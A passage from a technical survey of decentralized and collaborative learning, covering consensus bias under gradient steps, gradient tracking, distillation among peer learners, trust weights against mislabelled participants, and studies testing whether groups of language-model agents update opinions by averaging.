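For quadratic losses like these and any W, the final values are those of the anchored model with λ = 1/η. This follows from setting x = Wx − η(x − u), moving the −ηx term to the left, and dividing by 1 + η. The last two columns of the table therefore also apply to gradient steps with η = 0.1 and η = 0.01. A small step size keeps a well-connected group close together, but on the ring of 100 a step size of 0.01 still leaves 88% of the slowest-decaying disagreement.

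The average can be biased as well. Suppose learner 2's loss is three times as steep, 3(x − 1)²/2, so that the sum of the two losses is smallest at 0.75. With η = 0.1 and uniform averaging, the learners settle at 0.652 and 0.783, with mean 0.717. With η = 0.01 the mean is 0.746. Yuan and colleagues prove that, for losses that curve upwards strongly enough, learners approach the best solution exponentially until they are within a distance proportional to the step size, and then stop improving. *Distributed Consensus, Optimization, and Learning under Communication Constraints* (2026) calls this remaining error the *steady-state bias*. It depends on the step size, the mixing matrix and how much the learners' gradients differ.

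The same source describes variants that take the gradient step before or after averaging. The order affects the measured disagreement. If the two learners take the gradient step first and then average uniformly, they agree exactly after every averaging and are η apart after every gradient step. With weaker mixing, they disagree even right after averaging. If each gives the other a weight of only 0.1 and η = 0.1, they are still 0.29 apart at that point.

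Learners often take many gradient steps between averagings to send fewer messages. After K steps from a common value, the two learners are 1 − (1 − η)^K apart. For η = 0.1, the gap is 0.1 after one step, 0.65 after ten and 0.99 after fifty, and it cannot exceed 1, the distance between the two local optima. *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) proves a general version, in which disagreement levels off at a value that depends on how much the learners' data differ. Averaging more often per gradient step reduces disagreement. On the ring of ten with η = 0.1, ten averagings per step cut the surviving share of the slowest pattern from 0.44 to 0.12.

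The step size can also shrink over time. *On Nonconvex Decentralized Gradient Descent* (2016) shows that if the step size decreases like 1/(k + 1)^ε after k steps, for some ε between 0 and 1, and the gradients stay bounded, disagreement goes to zero at the same rate. But the learners also learn more and more slowly.

The spread also depends on where the data sit on the graph. Dandi, Koloskova and colleagues (2022), in *Data-heterogeneity-aware Mixing for Decentralized Learning*, consider a ring on which three kinds of data repeat in order, so that each learner and its two neighbours together hold all three. Averaging over such groups of three then gives every learner the mean gradient of the whole ring. With 99 learners, anchors 0, 0.5 and 1, and η = 0.1, the update of Yuan and colleagues leaves a spread of 0.09 in the repeating order. If learners with the same anchor instead sit together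 in three blocks of 33, the spread stays within 0.001 of 1, because the other blocks have almost no effect on learners in the middle of a block.

Dandi and colleagues propose a measure of data differences that accounts for the mixing matrix, and show that it can replace the older measure, which ignores the graph, in the bound on training time. Their method periodically recomputes the mixing weights to make this measure small, and this improved test performance on image and text tasks.

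### Gradient tracking

Research on this problem began with methods for convex losses and shrinking step sizes. In 2017 Lian and colleagues applied the approach to machine learning, using noisy gradients from small batches of data, and called it decentralized stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They showed that it could match the speed-up learners get from a central server. Other work has tried to remove the bias without shrinking the step size. An early example is *EXTRA* (2014), which converges to the exact solution with a fixed step size.

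Gradient tracking does the same by means of the running estimate, y_i, that each learner keeps of the group's mean gradient. At the start, y_i is learner i's own gradient. In the form that Liu and colleagues use, each round has two updates:

1. Every learner j computes x_j − ηy_j, and learner i's new x_i is the weighted average of these results.
2. Learner i averages the y values with the same weights, then adds the change in its own gradient since the last round.

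If W is doubly stochastic, averaging leaves the mean of the y values unchanged, and adding the gradient changes keeps it equal to the mean of the current gradients. If the process stops moving, every learner must hold the same y, which is the mean gradient. The mean of the x values changes by −η times that gradient in every round, so the mean gradient must be zero. Then x = Wx, and all the learners hold the same x. The process can therefore rest only where the learners agree and the gradient of the group's total loss is zero.

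With η = 0.1 and each learner starting at its own optimum, the two learners with losses of different steepness both hold 0.5 after the first round, then 0.55, then 0.59. Each round after the first removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.75. Plain gradient steps with the same η left them at 0.652 and 0.783. The improvement requires learners to send y as well as x, which doubles the size of each message.

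*High-Probability Convergence in Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Gradient Tracking* (2026) lists gradient tracking, exact diffusion and EXTRA as the most widely used corrections of this kind. With a fixed step size, they converge exactly only if the gradients have no noise. *Improved Convergence for Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Biased Gradients* (2026) combines tracking with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. This combination removes the error due to different data even when the gradients have a constant bias, for example from compressed messages, but an error that depends on the bias remains. *On the Limits of Momentum in Decentralized and Federated Optimization* (2025) finds that classical momentum alone cannot fully overcome differences in data.

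In 2022 Dandi and colleagues noted that tracking methods had performed worse than plain decentralized SGD in deep learning, despite their better theoretical guarantees. Like parameter averaging, tracking requires models of the same shape, so learners with different architectures have to exchange predictions instead.

### Different architectures: a bound with three permanent terms

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed such learners in *Convergence Theory of Knowledge Distillation in Asynchronous P2P Gossip Learning Network*, without assuming that they fit their targets exactly. The learners have no server or common clock. At each event, the algorithm picks a random link in the graph, and the two learners it connects each take a training step. Each learner's objective gives weight 1 − α to its own labels and weight α to matching the other's predictions on shared images.

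Fang and colleagues measure disagreement as the average squared distance between a learner's predictions and the group's mean prediction on these images. They bound the sum of two quantities, averaged over T exchanges: a multiple of this disagreement, and the squared gradient of the group's loss at the mean prediction. The sum is at most

C_0/(ηT) + C_1 η + C_2 B² + C_3 ζ².

The first term fades with time. The other three stay:

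- The term C_1 η comes from noise in the gradients and from the finite size of each step, and shrinks with the step size.
- B² is a capacity term, the average squared distance between the best predictor for the group's task and the nearest one that each architecture can represent.
- ζ² measures how far the learners' own gradients differ from the group's mean gradient because their data differ.

A smaller step size η cannot remove the last two terms. In the underlying recursion, each exchange multiplies disagreement by at most 1 − rη, for some constant r, and then adds contributions from capacity and data that are proportional to η. The reduction and these additions both scale with η, so the level at which they balance does not depend on it. Noise adds an amount proportional to η², so its contribution to the final level is proportional to η.

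To show that the data term reflects real disagreement, Fang and colleagues give an example with two identical learners, no noise and enough capacity, whose local losses are quadratics centred on b and −b. Their disagreement settles at a non-zero level that does not depend on η. If the pull towards the other learner is also quadratic, the resting point satisfies x_i = αx_j + (1 − α)u_i, the anchored swap from earlier. With α = 1/2, the final gap is a third of the distance between the two optima. In distillation η scales both pulls, so their ratio stays the same, whereas in parameter averaging it scales only one of them.

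The theorem depends on strong conditions. The models' outputs must be bounded, which guarantees a smallest class probability. The guaranteed speed is proportional to this probability, as it was in the repair of Theorem 1. With the limits that Fang and colleagues use in their experiments, it is only about 0.0007. Two further assumptions connect training with predictions:

- A small change in the parameters must change the predictions in a controlled way, described by a matrix that stays fixed during training. Results for very wide networks support this, but it need not hold for ordinary networks, whose internal features change as they learn.
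- A large enough part of what a learner's data and its neighbours' predictions ask for must lie in directions in which its model can actually move.

Finally, the pull towards agreement must be strong enough relative to the drift from local training, and a smaller step size does not guarantee this. Fang and colleagues propose ways to check the two assumptions on saved models but report no such measurements, so their experiments test the theorem's consequences without showing that its assumptions hold.

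### Twenty learners and 70,000 exchanges

The experiments use 20 learners on CIFAR-10, linked by a random connected graph. Each learner holds its own share of the images, with an uneven mix of classes, and first takes 1,500 training steps alone. Then 70,000 exchanges follow (100,000 in one run), with α = 0.5 and 2,000 test images as the shared inputs. Fang and colleagues tested four groups of models, from 20 identical networks to a mixture of three architectures, and ran each group with two random seeds. Each group also had a control run in which the learners trained without exchanging anything.

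Across the eight main runs, disagreement fell by a factor of 40 to 61, to between 0.00028 and 0.00041. In the four control runs it stayed between 0.0136 and 0.0151. The table shows the runs that have a matching control.

| Models | Parameters (millions) | Final disagreement with exchange | Times lower than without exchange | Accuracy of the pooled predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 identical ResNets | 2.8 | 0.00037 | 36 | 72.9% |
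| ResNets of three widths | 0.7–6.3 | 0.00033 | 41 | 72.1% |
| ResNets, wider range | 0.7–11.2 | 0.00029 | 48 | 72.6% |
| Three architectures | 1.3–11.2 | 0.00037 | 41 | 53.5% |

These numbers are squared distances, which makes the drop look larger. In ordinary distance, a typical learner was about 0.12 from the group's mean without exchange and about 0.02 with it, roughly a sixfold reduction. The distances are also between softened predictions, made by dividing the outputs by 4 before converting them to probabilities, and the unsoftened predictions can differ more.

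As the theorem suggests, disagreement did not reach zero, but the experiments don't show which term accounts for what remained. Fang and colleagues varied the step size from 0.0125 to 0.1. In the three ResNet groups, the estimated final disagreement was about 0.0012 at the smallest step size and 0.0004 at 0.05, then rose slightly at 0.1. Fang and colleagues explain the high level at small steps by the fading term, since a fixed number of exchanges produces less mixing when each step is small. Every run used the same degree of class imbalance, so there is no comparison with evenly divided data, which would have isolated the effect of ζ². Fang and colleagues measured agreement on the same 2,000 images the learners used to compare predictions, so the results don't show how far the learners agree on other images.

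They ran parameter averaging only for the identical networks, the only group where it is possible. It left more disagreement, 0.0013, but the pooled predictions were 90.5% accurate. That run also used momentum, so the two methods are not directly comparable. The control runs are a closer comparison. In all four groups, the learners that never exchanged predictions had more accurate pooled predictions.

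## Does agreement improve the predictions? Experiments with trust weights

An exchange will probably make the pooled predictions somewhat less accurate, as it did for the learners of Fang and colleagues. Pooling cancels errors that differ between learners, but learners that agree make the same errors, so their pool is no better than any one of them. A participant benefits only if its own model predicts better after the exchange than after training alone. Fan and colleagues made this comparison in 2023.

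### Ten learners and six hospitals

The experiments divided CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 among ten learners and drew each learner's share of each class at random, so one learner might have many cat images and almost no truck images. The six hospitals were the learners for the skin-lesion images. The score for these images is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the eight classes, so rare lesions count as much as common ones. The CIFAR runs lasted 50 rounds, and the hospital runs, which started from a pretrained network, lasted 20.

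The experiments compare training alone, four federated methods that average parameters, plain averaging of predictions (every weight is 1/N), and learned trust with cosine weights. Learners computed the cosine weights either once or in every round. In a second set of runs, two learners trained on flipped labels, and the score is the average over the other learners.

| Data | Labels | Training alone | Best parameter-averaging method | Plain averaging of predictions | Learned trust, computed once | Learned trust, recomputed |
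|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | good | 0.475 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| CIFAR-100 | good | 0.178 | 0.317 | 0.311 | 0.319 | 0.308 |
| Skin lesions | good | 0.248 | 0.279 | 0.290 | 0.302 | 0.291 |
| CIFAR-10 | two learners flipped | 0.470 | 0.575 | 0.596 | 0.605 | 0.608 |
| CIFAR-100 | two learners flipped | 0.171 | 0.308 | 0.285 | 0.300 | 0.306 |
| Skin lesions | two learners flipped | 0.217 | 0.243 | 0.247 | 0.249 | 0.269 |

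Exchanging predictions added 13 to 14 percentage points on both CIFAR sets with good labels, whichever weights the learners used. The choice of weights mattered much less. With good labels, plain averaging and recomputed trust were never more than 0.6 points apart. With flipped labels, recomputed trust led by 1.2, 2.1 and 2.2 points. Plain averaging lost 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on CIFAR-100 when labels were flipped, while recomputed trust lost only 0.4 and 0.2. On CIFAR-100 with flipped labels, the parameter-averaging method FedDyn still did slightly better than recomputed trust, with 0.308 against 0.306.

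Each number is the mean of three runs, and the paper gives no standard deviations. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, two such means have to differ by about 2.3 points to be significant at the 5% level. The 1.2-point gap on CIFAR-10 would be significant only if the standard deviation were below about 0.5 points, and the 2.1-point gap on CIFAR-100 only if it were below about 0.9. In a similar CIFAR-10 experiment, Kovalchuk and colleagues report standard deviations over three runs that range from 0.05 to 2.69 points, and half are above 0.6.

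The gain over training alone is clear, but the differences with good labels are too small to interpret. The lead with flipped labels is plausible but not established on any one dataset. It goes the same way on all three, which would happen by chance one time in eight if the weights made no difference.

All the scores are accuracies on the shared inputs X\*. No learner saw the true labels of these images, but the learners that exchanged predictions trained on pseudo-labels for them in every round. The scores therefore measure how well the group labelled X\*, and accuracy on new images could be lower. X\* is also small, with 300 skin-lesion images and at most 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, so 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 is at most 36 images.

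### When a learner with bad data has the least influence

In the flipped-label runs, the two bad learners received the least total weight in the matrix that Fan and colleagues inspected midway through training. Their Proposition 4 gives conditions under which a single learner b with bad data ends up with the smallest influence weight. Two things must hold in every round until the learners agree:

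- Every other learner gives b the smallest weight in its row.
- The column of b has the smallest sum, so b receives the least weight in total, including the weight it gives itself.

The proof shows that a product of two matrices with these properties has them too. Let P and Q be the matrices, and compare column b of PQ with the column of some other learner c. The difference between the two column sums is the sum, over all learners k, of

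(sum of column k in P) × (q_kc − q_kb).

The second factor can be negative only when k is b. Replacing every column sum of P with the smallest one, that of column b, therefore cannot increase the total. The new total is that smallest sum times the sum of column c in Q minus that of column b, and it is positive. The other property follows by the same steps, with a single row of P in place of the column sums. Once all rows of the product are equal, each column sum is N times an influence weight, so b has the smallest influence weight.

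The second condition is needed because a bad learner can gain influence by putting most of its weight on itself. Suppose learners 1 and 2 both use the weights (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), and learner 3, the bad one, uses (0.05, 0.05, 0.9). Learners 1 and 2 give learner 3 their smallest weight, but its column sums to 1.1 and its influence weight is 0.5. If learner 3 uses (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) instead, its column sums to 0.8 and its influence weight falls to 0.2.

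The proposition guarantees only that the bad learner has the lowest influence weight, which in a group of ten could still be just under a tenth. For several bad learners, Fan and colleagues need further conditions. One is that every learner, good or bad, gives each good learner at least as much weight as it gives any bad learner other than itself. Two hospitals that make the same labelling mistake would tend to violate this condition, because their predictions resemble each other.

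### Trust measures resemblance

This points to the weakness of the cosine rule. Nobody has labels for X\*, so each learner compares the others' predictions with its own and trusts those who agree with it. If the confidence factor is the same for all inputs, it cancels, and the similarity between two learners is the same in both directions. With fixed weights, a learner's influence is then proportional to the sum of its similarities to all members of the group, including itself, because π_i w_ij = π_j w_ji for every pair, as in the Metropolis–Hastings rule. The cosine rule therefore gives the most influence to the learners whose predictions are most typical of the group.

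Weighting by similarity helps if the bad learners are a minority. Suppose ten learners answer a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes. Eight give "yes" a probability of 0.9, and two give it 0.1. The cosine similarity between the two groups' predictions is 0.22. The two wrong learners then have 10% of the influence, compared with 20% under plain averaging, and the agreed probability of "yes" is 0.82 instead of 0.74. But if six learners are wrong and four are right, the wrong learners' influence rises from 60% to 66%, and the probability of "yes" falls from 0.42 to 0.37. The flipped-label experiments had two bad learners, so they tested the case in which the weights help.

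Weighting by confidence doesn't help if the learners are confident in their shared error. Fan and colleagues argue that the learners' own labels offer some protection against malicious participants. Agreeing on bad predictions would increase the good learners' loss on their own data, so training on that data would keep them from agreeing. This is the effect of the anchors described in the previous section, and it protects accuracy by preventing agreement.

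### Weak and strong models

In another experiment, half the learners used the same networks as before and the other half used a linear model on the raw pixels. Learned trust did better than both plain averaging and training alone. On CIFAR-100, the five linear learners gave more trust to the five networks than they received, as they should. Fan and colleagues warn, however, that such a group may never agree.

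For example, suppose X\* consists of the inputs −1, 0 and 1, with true values 1, 0 and 1, and both learners have these correct labels. Learner 1 can fit any three values, but learner 2 can only fit a straight line, and its best fit is the constant 2/3. On its own, learner 1 would predict all three values exactly. With equal weights, squared errors and λ = 0.5, its predictions settle at 0.93, 0.13 and 0.93, while learner 2 stays at 2/3 everywhere. More rounds do not close the gap, and the exchange has made learner 1 less accurate.

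If learner 1 gives itself a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5, its predictions settle at 0.98, 0.03 and 0.98. Well-chosen weights therefore limit the damage but don't produce agreement. If neither learner had labels of its own, the gap between them would halve every round and they would come to agree, but on the flat line. Strong and weak models can fully agree only on predictions that the weak ones can represent.

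### Weights for each input

The cosine rule averages over all of X\*, so each learner gives another the same weight on every image. But a learner that has seen only cats and dogs may predict those images well but not images of trucks. Kovalchuk and colleagues therefore set the weights separately for each input.

Their 20 learners send a server their predictions on a public set of unlabelled inputs. Each also sends a density model of its outputs on labelled examples held back from training, with one bell-shaped cluster for each class it knows. For each public input, the server weights each learner in proportion to the density that the learner's model gives its output, which measures how typical that output is. These weights tend to concentrate on a few learners, so a smoothed version uses the fourth root of the density. If one learner's density is 55 times another's, their weights are 0.98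 and 0.02 under the plain rule and 0.73 and 0.27 under the smoothed one.

For each input, the mixing matrix has identical rows, so a single averaging step gives all learners the same pooled targets, and they then train on these. Lasting agreement between the models is not the aim, and every round begins with training on private data. The table gives the best test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, with standard deviations over three runs.

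| Classes that each learner has seen | Plain averaging | Density weights | Smoothed density weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 21.70 ± 2.15 | 39.51 ± 2.69 | 38.33 ± 0.63 |
| 5 of 10 | 65.33 ± 2.65 | 68.96 ± 0.40 | 71.38 ± 0.27 |
| 7 of 10 | 72.55 ± 0.96 | 71.23 ± 0.15 | 73.94 ± 0.21 |
| 9 of 10 | 75.42 ± 0.05 | 73.16 ± 0.13 | 74.98 ± 0.21 |

When each learner knows two classes, most predictions on any image are guesses, and the density weights nearly double the accuracy. When each knows nine, plain averaging is more accurate, because concentrating the weights cancels less of the learners' independent error. The same reversal appears on CIFAR-100, where smoothed weights are 8 points more accurate than plain averaging with 20 classes per learner and 1 point less accurate with 90. It also fits the results of Fan and colleagues with good labels, where the learners were about equally informed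 and trust weights helped little.

The density measures whether an input resembles the learner's training data, not whether the labels in that data are correct. A learner trained on flipped labels can still produce typical outputs for familiar images, and the rule would then give it full weight.

### Checking neighbours against one's own labels

To catch wrong labels, a learner needs some reliable labels. In *Learned Neighbor Trust for Collaborative Deployment in Model-Agnostic Decentralized Learning*, Lanier, Ge and colleagues (2026) let each learner use its own labelled examples to test its neighbours. The 50 learners form a sparse graph, with about four neighbours each. Most run a small network, and a few well-connected ones run a larger one. A learner sends images to its neighbours and gets class probabilities back, so the learners share no models or labels.

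Each learner sets aside a fifth of its labelled data and counts how often each neighbour classifies these examples correctly in each class. A small neural network converts these counts and a few other statistics, such as how much the neighbour's mix of classes resembles the learner's own, into weights. The learner trains that network to make the weighted pool as accurate as possible on the examples it set aside. It uses the weights to make pseudo-labels during training and to pool its neighbours' answers when it classifies a new image.

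The goal is now for each learner to do well on its own mix of classes, rather than for the learners to agree. The rows of the weight matrix should therefore differ, and two learners may give different predictions for the same image. The group also does not average repeatedly at prediction time.

On CIFAR-10, the pooled answers were 86.5% accurate (± 1.7 over three runs), against 79.5% (± 1.5) for the best rival method that exchanges only outputs and 79.1% for training alone. The comparison with the rival is uneven because its learners answer with only their own model. Without pooling, the models trained by Lanier and colleagues reached 82.9%. On CIFAR-100, pooling reached 61.5%, but the individual models were slightly worse than the rival's, at 55.7% against 56.9%. Learners that skipped the training on pseudo-labels and only pooled still reached 84.3% on CIFAR-10, so most of the gain comes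 from consulting good neighbours at prediction time, and a smaller part comes from learning from them.

The labels seem to matter more than how the learner processes them. A simpler rule based only on each neighbour's accuracy per class reached 84.9%, within one standard deviation of the full method. When learners set aside only 5% of their data, about 50 examples each, accuracy fell to 82.2%. Lanier and colleagues prove a bound consistent with this drop. With m examples set aside, the pool's loss exceeds that of the best possible weights by at most an amount that shrinks like 1/√m and grows only slowly with the number of neighbours.

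With this approach, a learner can check its neighbours only on the kinds of examples it has labels for, so the check could mislead on a target that differs from the learner's own data. The cosine rule avoids this limit.

### Deciding when to ignore the others

Two methods from September 2026 drop the shared inputs. Learners send one another copies of their models, and each runs the others' models on its own training images. This requires more communication than sending predictions, but learners now compare predictions only on images with true labels.

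Bilbeisi, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CRAD*, weight each model separately for each class by the precision of its measured accuracy, which is 1 divided by the variance of the estimate. Precision rises with the number of examples, so a model with good results on many examples counts more than one with good results on five. But precision is also high for a model that is reliably wrong. With 96 examples of a class, a model that gets 90% right and one that gets 10% right receive the same weight, and a model that gets half right receives less than either. Bilbeisi and colleagues therefore first discard, for each class, models with few training examples and then those that deviate most from the group's consensus. This works only if unreliable models are a minority, which the cosine rule also requires.

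Ying and Tian (2026), in *CALM*, point out that models trained on similarly skewed data can agree, with confidence, on the wrong class. They combine three weights:

- For each class, a model's weight falls exponentially with its distance from the group's average prediction.
- For each image, the pull towards the pooled prediction weakens when the models disagree about it.
- The pull also shrinks with the square root of the probability that the pooled prediction gives to the true label. If that probability is 0.81, the factor is 0.9, and if it is 0.04, the factor is 0.2.

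Ying and Tian tested this on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with 50 learners, ten of which took part in each round. Plain averaging reached 44.24% accuracy. Class weights alone raised this to 58.53%, about the same as the 58.57% from discarding outlying models. Adding the disagreement factor gave 63.84%, and adding the true-label factor gave 71.50%. These two factors, which determine when a learner follows the group less, added 13 points to the result from class weights alone. The method doesn't aim for full agreement either, since a learner largely ignores a consensus that contradicts its own labels.

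On CIFAR-10 the method reached 39.83%, compared with 28.43% for plain averaging, 39.60% for discarding outliers and 40.07% for an earlier method, DFML. Without standard deviations, the differences among the top three results are too small to interpret. Ying and Tian also report that the combined per-image factor separates right pooled predictions from wrong ones almost perfectly. Part of that separation is built in, because the factor uses the true label, which also determines whether a prediction is right.

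### What to measure

Anyone who runs such a system should first measure the spread on X\*, because the convergence theorems describe that quantity. Each shared input and class has its own spread. Both the average and the largest value are useful, because the average can be small even when the learners still disagree completely on a few inputs. A control group that trains for just as long without exchange shows how much of the decline in spread is due to the exchange.

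Measuring the same spread on held-out inputs, which no learner has used for training or exchange, shows whether the agreement extends beyond X\*. Fang and colleagues used one set of images for both purposes and recommend separating the two in future work.

Experiments need to measure accuracy on held-out labeled inputs, for each learner as well as for the pool, and compare it with training alone and plain averaging. Disagreement between learners is no substitute for this measurement. Fang and colleagues ran their group of three architectures twice, with different random seeds. Final disagreement was nearly the same, 0.00037 and 0.00031, but the pooled predictions were 53.5% accurate in the run with more disagreement and 32.9% accurate in the other. If accuracy varies by 1 point from run to run, it takes about a dozen runs of each method to detect a difference of 1.2 points reliably.

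Learners can also agree by all giving the same uninformative answer, such as a probability of 0.1 for each of ten classes on every input. Fang and colleagues rule this out by showing that accuracy stays well above chance. Without labels, one can subtract the average entropy of a learner's individual predictions from the entropy of its average prediction over all inputs. The difference is zero if the learner gives the same prediction for every input, whether that is equal probabilities or "cat" with certainty. It reaches its maximum, 2.3 for ten classes, if the learner is certain about every input and uses all classes equally often. If the difference falls together with the spread, the learners may be agreeing by giving up information. A group that is confidently wrong can still pass this test, so the test cannot replace labelled examples.

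## Checking that agents average at all: measurements on language models

Every result on agreement so far assumes that a learner's new value lies between the lowest and highest values it has heard, counting its own. A program that computes weighted averages satisfies this automatically. But in groups of language models, the agents often read one another's messages and then state a new opinion, without a step that computes an average. We therefore have to measure whether they average, and the studies that have tried seem to disagree.

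### The realised weight

Suppose an agent gives a claim the probability x, hears a peer who gives it y, and changes its own probability to x′. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, divides the agent's change by its distance from the peer:

r = (x′ − x)/(y − x).

This is the *realised weight*, r. An agent that averages, putting weight w on the peer and 1 − w on itself, has r = w, which lies between 0 and 1. If an agent at 0.35 with a peer at 0.65 moves to 0.44, r is 0.3. If it moves away from the peer to 0.29, r is −0.2, and a mixing matrix would need an entry of −0.2 to reproduce the move, but row-stochastic matrices have no negative entries. Values above 1 also require a negative entry, since an agent that moves to 0.71 has r = 1.2 and so a weight of −0.2 on itself. Dhayalkar nonetheless regards these values as less serious, something to fix by choosing other parameters.

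If an agent's new prediction can fall up to d outside the range of predictions it has heard, the spread can grow by as much as 2d in a round, so a connected graph no longer guarantees agreement.

However, r can be negative even when the peer attracts the agent. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.6 to its own value, 0.1 to the peer's and 0.3 to a built-in opinion of 0.1. If the agent starts at 0.5 and the peer holds 0.8, the agent moves to 0.41, so r = −0.3. The peer still pulled the agent up, because the agent would have moved to 0.38 if the peer's weight had gone to the agent's own value. As in the section on anchors, a matrix with a third, stubborn member that holds 0.1 reproduces the move exactly. To tell attraction from repulsion, one can keep the agent's own value fixed and vary the peer's value y. If the agent's new value x′ rises with y, the peer attracts the agent, whatever the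 sign of r.

### Eight open models

Dhayalkar applied the test to eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The agents judged 45 claims, of which 15 are true, 15 are common myths and 15 have no settled answer. Each conversation showed the agent an earlier answer of its own and then a peer's estimate, phrased in one of four ways. Both numbers came from the same set of seven probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. In control runs, the agent had to reconsider without hearing from a peer. Including the controls, there were 73,080 exchanges. To avoid sampling noise, Dhayalkar computed each answer from the probabilities that the model gave to the possible two-digit percentages instead of sampling text.

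| Model (billions of parameters) | Left the range heard | Left it, stricter count | Moved away from the peer | Shift on true claims | Shift on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 68.3% | 38.0% | 21.9% | +0.229 | +0.248 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 46.9% | 10.2% | 18.6% | +0.100 | +0.096 |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 22.3% | 8.5% | 8.1% | +0.003 | −0.070 |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 38.1% | 12.7% | 21.5% | +0.069 | −0.025 |
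| Gemma 3 (4) | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.2% | +0.102 | −0.015 |
| Gemma 2 (9) | 38.0% | 4.9% | 24.2% | +0.107 | −0.040 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 41.4% | 3.7% | 14.3% | +0.187 | −0.088 |
| Mistral (7) | 35.2% | 8.5% | 4.7% | +0.050 | −0.084 |

If agents averaged, the first three columns of percentages would be zero. The stricter count includes only escapes that go against the drift the model shows without a peer, so a constant built-in opinion cannot easily explain them. The looser count is partly an effect of the design, because in one seventh of the exchanges the peer repeats the agent's own value, so the range is a single point and any change leaves it. The fourth column avoids this problem because Dhayalkar computed r only where agent and peer were at least 0.30 apart. In that column, at most a quarter of the updates moved away from the peer.

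The last two columns show how the average of two agents changes when each hears the other. In the smallest model it rises by about a quarter whether the claim is true or false, which suggests that the model tends to agree rather than weigh evidence. In Llama it rises on true claims and falls on false ones. If the agents were averaging and each gave the other the same weight, the average would not change. *Debate or Vote* (2025) makes a similar assumption in its model of debate, where an agent's expected belief stays the same if its neighbours' average belief equals its own.

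Dhayalkar counts these shifts, and the fact that r depends on the wording of the message, as two further failures of consensus theory. But only the escapes from the range contradict a premise of the argument in this reference. Row-stochastic weights need not preserve the average, and the theorems for changing weights allow them to depend on anything, including the message, as long as they do not fade too fast.

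### Twelve real agents

Single exchanges do not show what a group will do, so Dhayalkar also ran 640 groups of 12 agents for eight rounds. All agents in a group were copies of one model, and each heard one neighbour per round. The groups were connected as complete graphs, rings, stars, or small-world graphs, which combine local links with a few long-range ones. Depending on the model, the spread of the agents' values grew in 5.9% to 25.6% of rounds. When Dhayalkar replayed the same encounters from the same starting values with equal-weight averaging, the spread never grew.

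Changing the graph shifted the agents' final probability for false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model shifted it by up to 0.82. Groups of Llama agents ended at 0.14 and groups of Gemma 3 agents at 0.79. The tests used just two false claims, that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and that people use only a tenth of their brains.

The paper's title overstates what this comparison shows. With doubly stochastic weights, agents that average reach the plain average of their starting values on every connected graph, and the graph affects only the speed. A small effect of topology on the final value is therefore roughly what we should expect from averaging, except on graphs such as the star that give one agent extra influence. Averaging cannot explain why the final value depends so much on which model the agents run.

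### Ten thousand simulated agents

In Dhayalkar's larger populations, each of the 10,000 agents was simulated by a fitted rule instead of a language model. The rule looks up the measured response to the agent's own value and its peer's, and interpolates between the measured points. In the groups of 12, equal-weight averaging predicted the next step with 1.28 to 4.05 times the error of this rule. The simulations ran for 30 rounds on 27 random graphs, with the same four claims as the real groups.

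Many simulated groups agreed, at least by Dhayalkar's fairly loose criterion of a standard deviation below 0.12. For the six models with published rates, between 90.7% and 100% of the runs without stubborn agents met it. But the groups often agreed on a value that averaging does not predict. With the rules fitted to the two smallest models, groups that started at an average of 0.3 ended at the same value as groups that started at 0.7. With the rules for Qwen2.5 (7) and Gemma 3, 83% and 88% of runs ended with the agents believing the false claims. The final value also depended on how messages were worded. Groups that used the Qwen2.5 (3) rule ended at 0.30 on average if the peers sounded certain and at 0.61 if they hedged.

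Measures of the graph's connectivity explained none of the variation in the final average. This result has the same limitation as the one for real groups, because connectivity should affect how fast the agents agree rather than the value they agree on.

### Two studies that start from DeGroot's model

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, measured the speed of consensus and its value separately. Twenty copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed a topic such as Bitcoin, veganism or remote work for 80 rounds on random graphs. The prompts told each agent how much weight to give its own previous opinion, either 60% or 80%, and to divide the rest equally among its neighbours. Another language model scored every message for or against the topic.

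The agents usually came to agree. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of their final opinions was 0.083 on average, and 0.165 when the prompts left out the numbers for the self-weights. The time it took to halve the disagreement closely followed the formula for averaging, ln 2/(−ln λ), where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue modulus of the mixing matrix. But the theory did not predict the value they agreed on. Its prediction was off by 0.32 on average and fell in the right category ("for", "neutral" or "against") 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Groups that started mostly in favour of Bitcoin could still end up against it, while on veganism the agents leaned in favour.

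He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that some models follow DeGroot's equation closely, in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*. Five copies of a model, with starting opinions from strongly positive to strongly negative, spent 20 rounds discussing what kind of person a fictional Noah is. Each copy was prompted to combine the others' messages with its own previous opinion. He and colleagues scored the sentiment of each message and fitted the row-stochastic matrix that best predicted each round's scores from those of the round before.

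| Model | Sum of squared errors | Typical error per opinion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0087 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 0.1070 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.3276 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.4675 | 0.07 |
| Mistral Large | 1.1025 | 0.11 |

(The last column spreads the sum over five agents and 19 transitions.)

The fit for DeepSeek V3 is nearly perfect, but this method is an easier test than Dhayalkar's because it fits the weights and tests them on the same rounds. Once a group has agreed, every row-stochastic matrix correctly predicts that nothing changes, so a group that agrees early gets a low error with almost any weights. The method also does not allow negative weights, so it cannot detect them. In a group of five different models, seven of the 25 fitted weights were exactly zero. A zero can mean that an agent ignored a peer, or that the constraint kept the weight from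 going negative.

### A pull that all copies share

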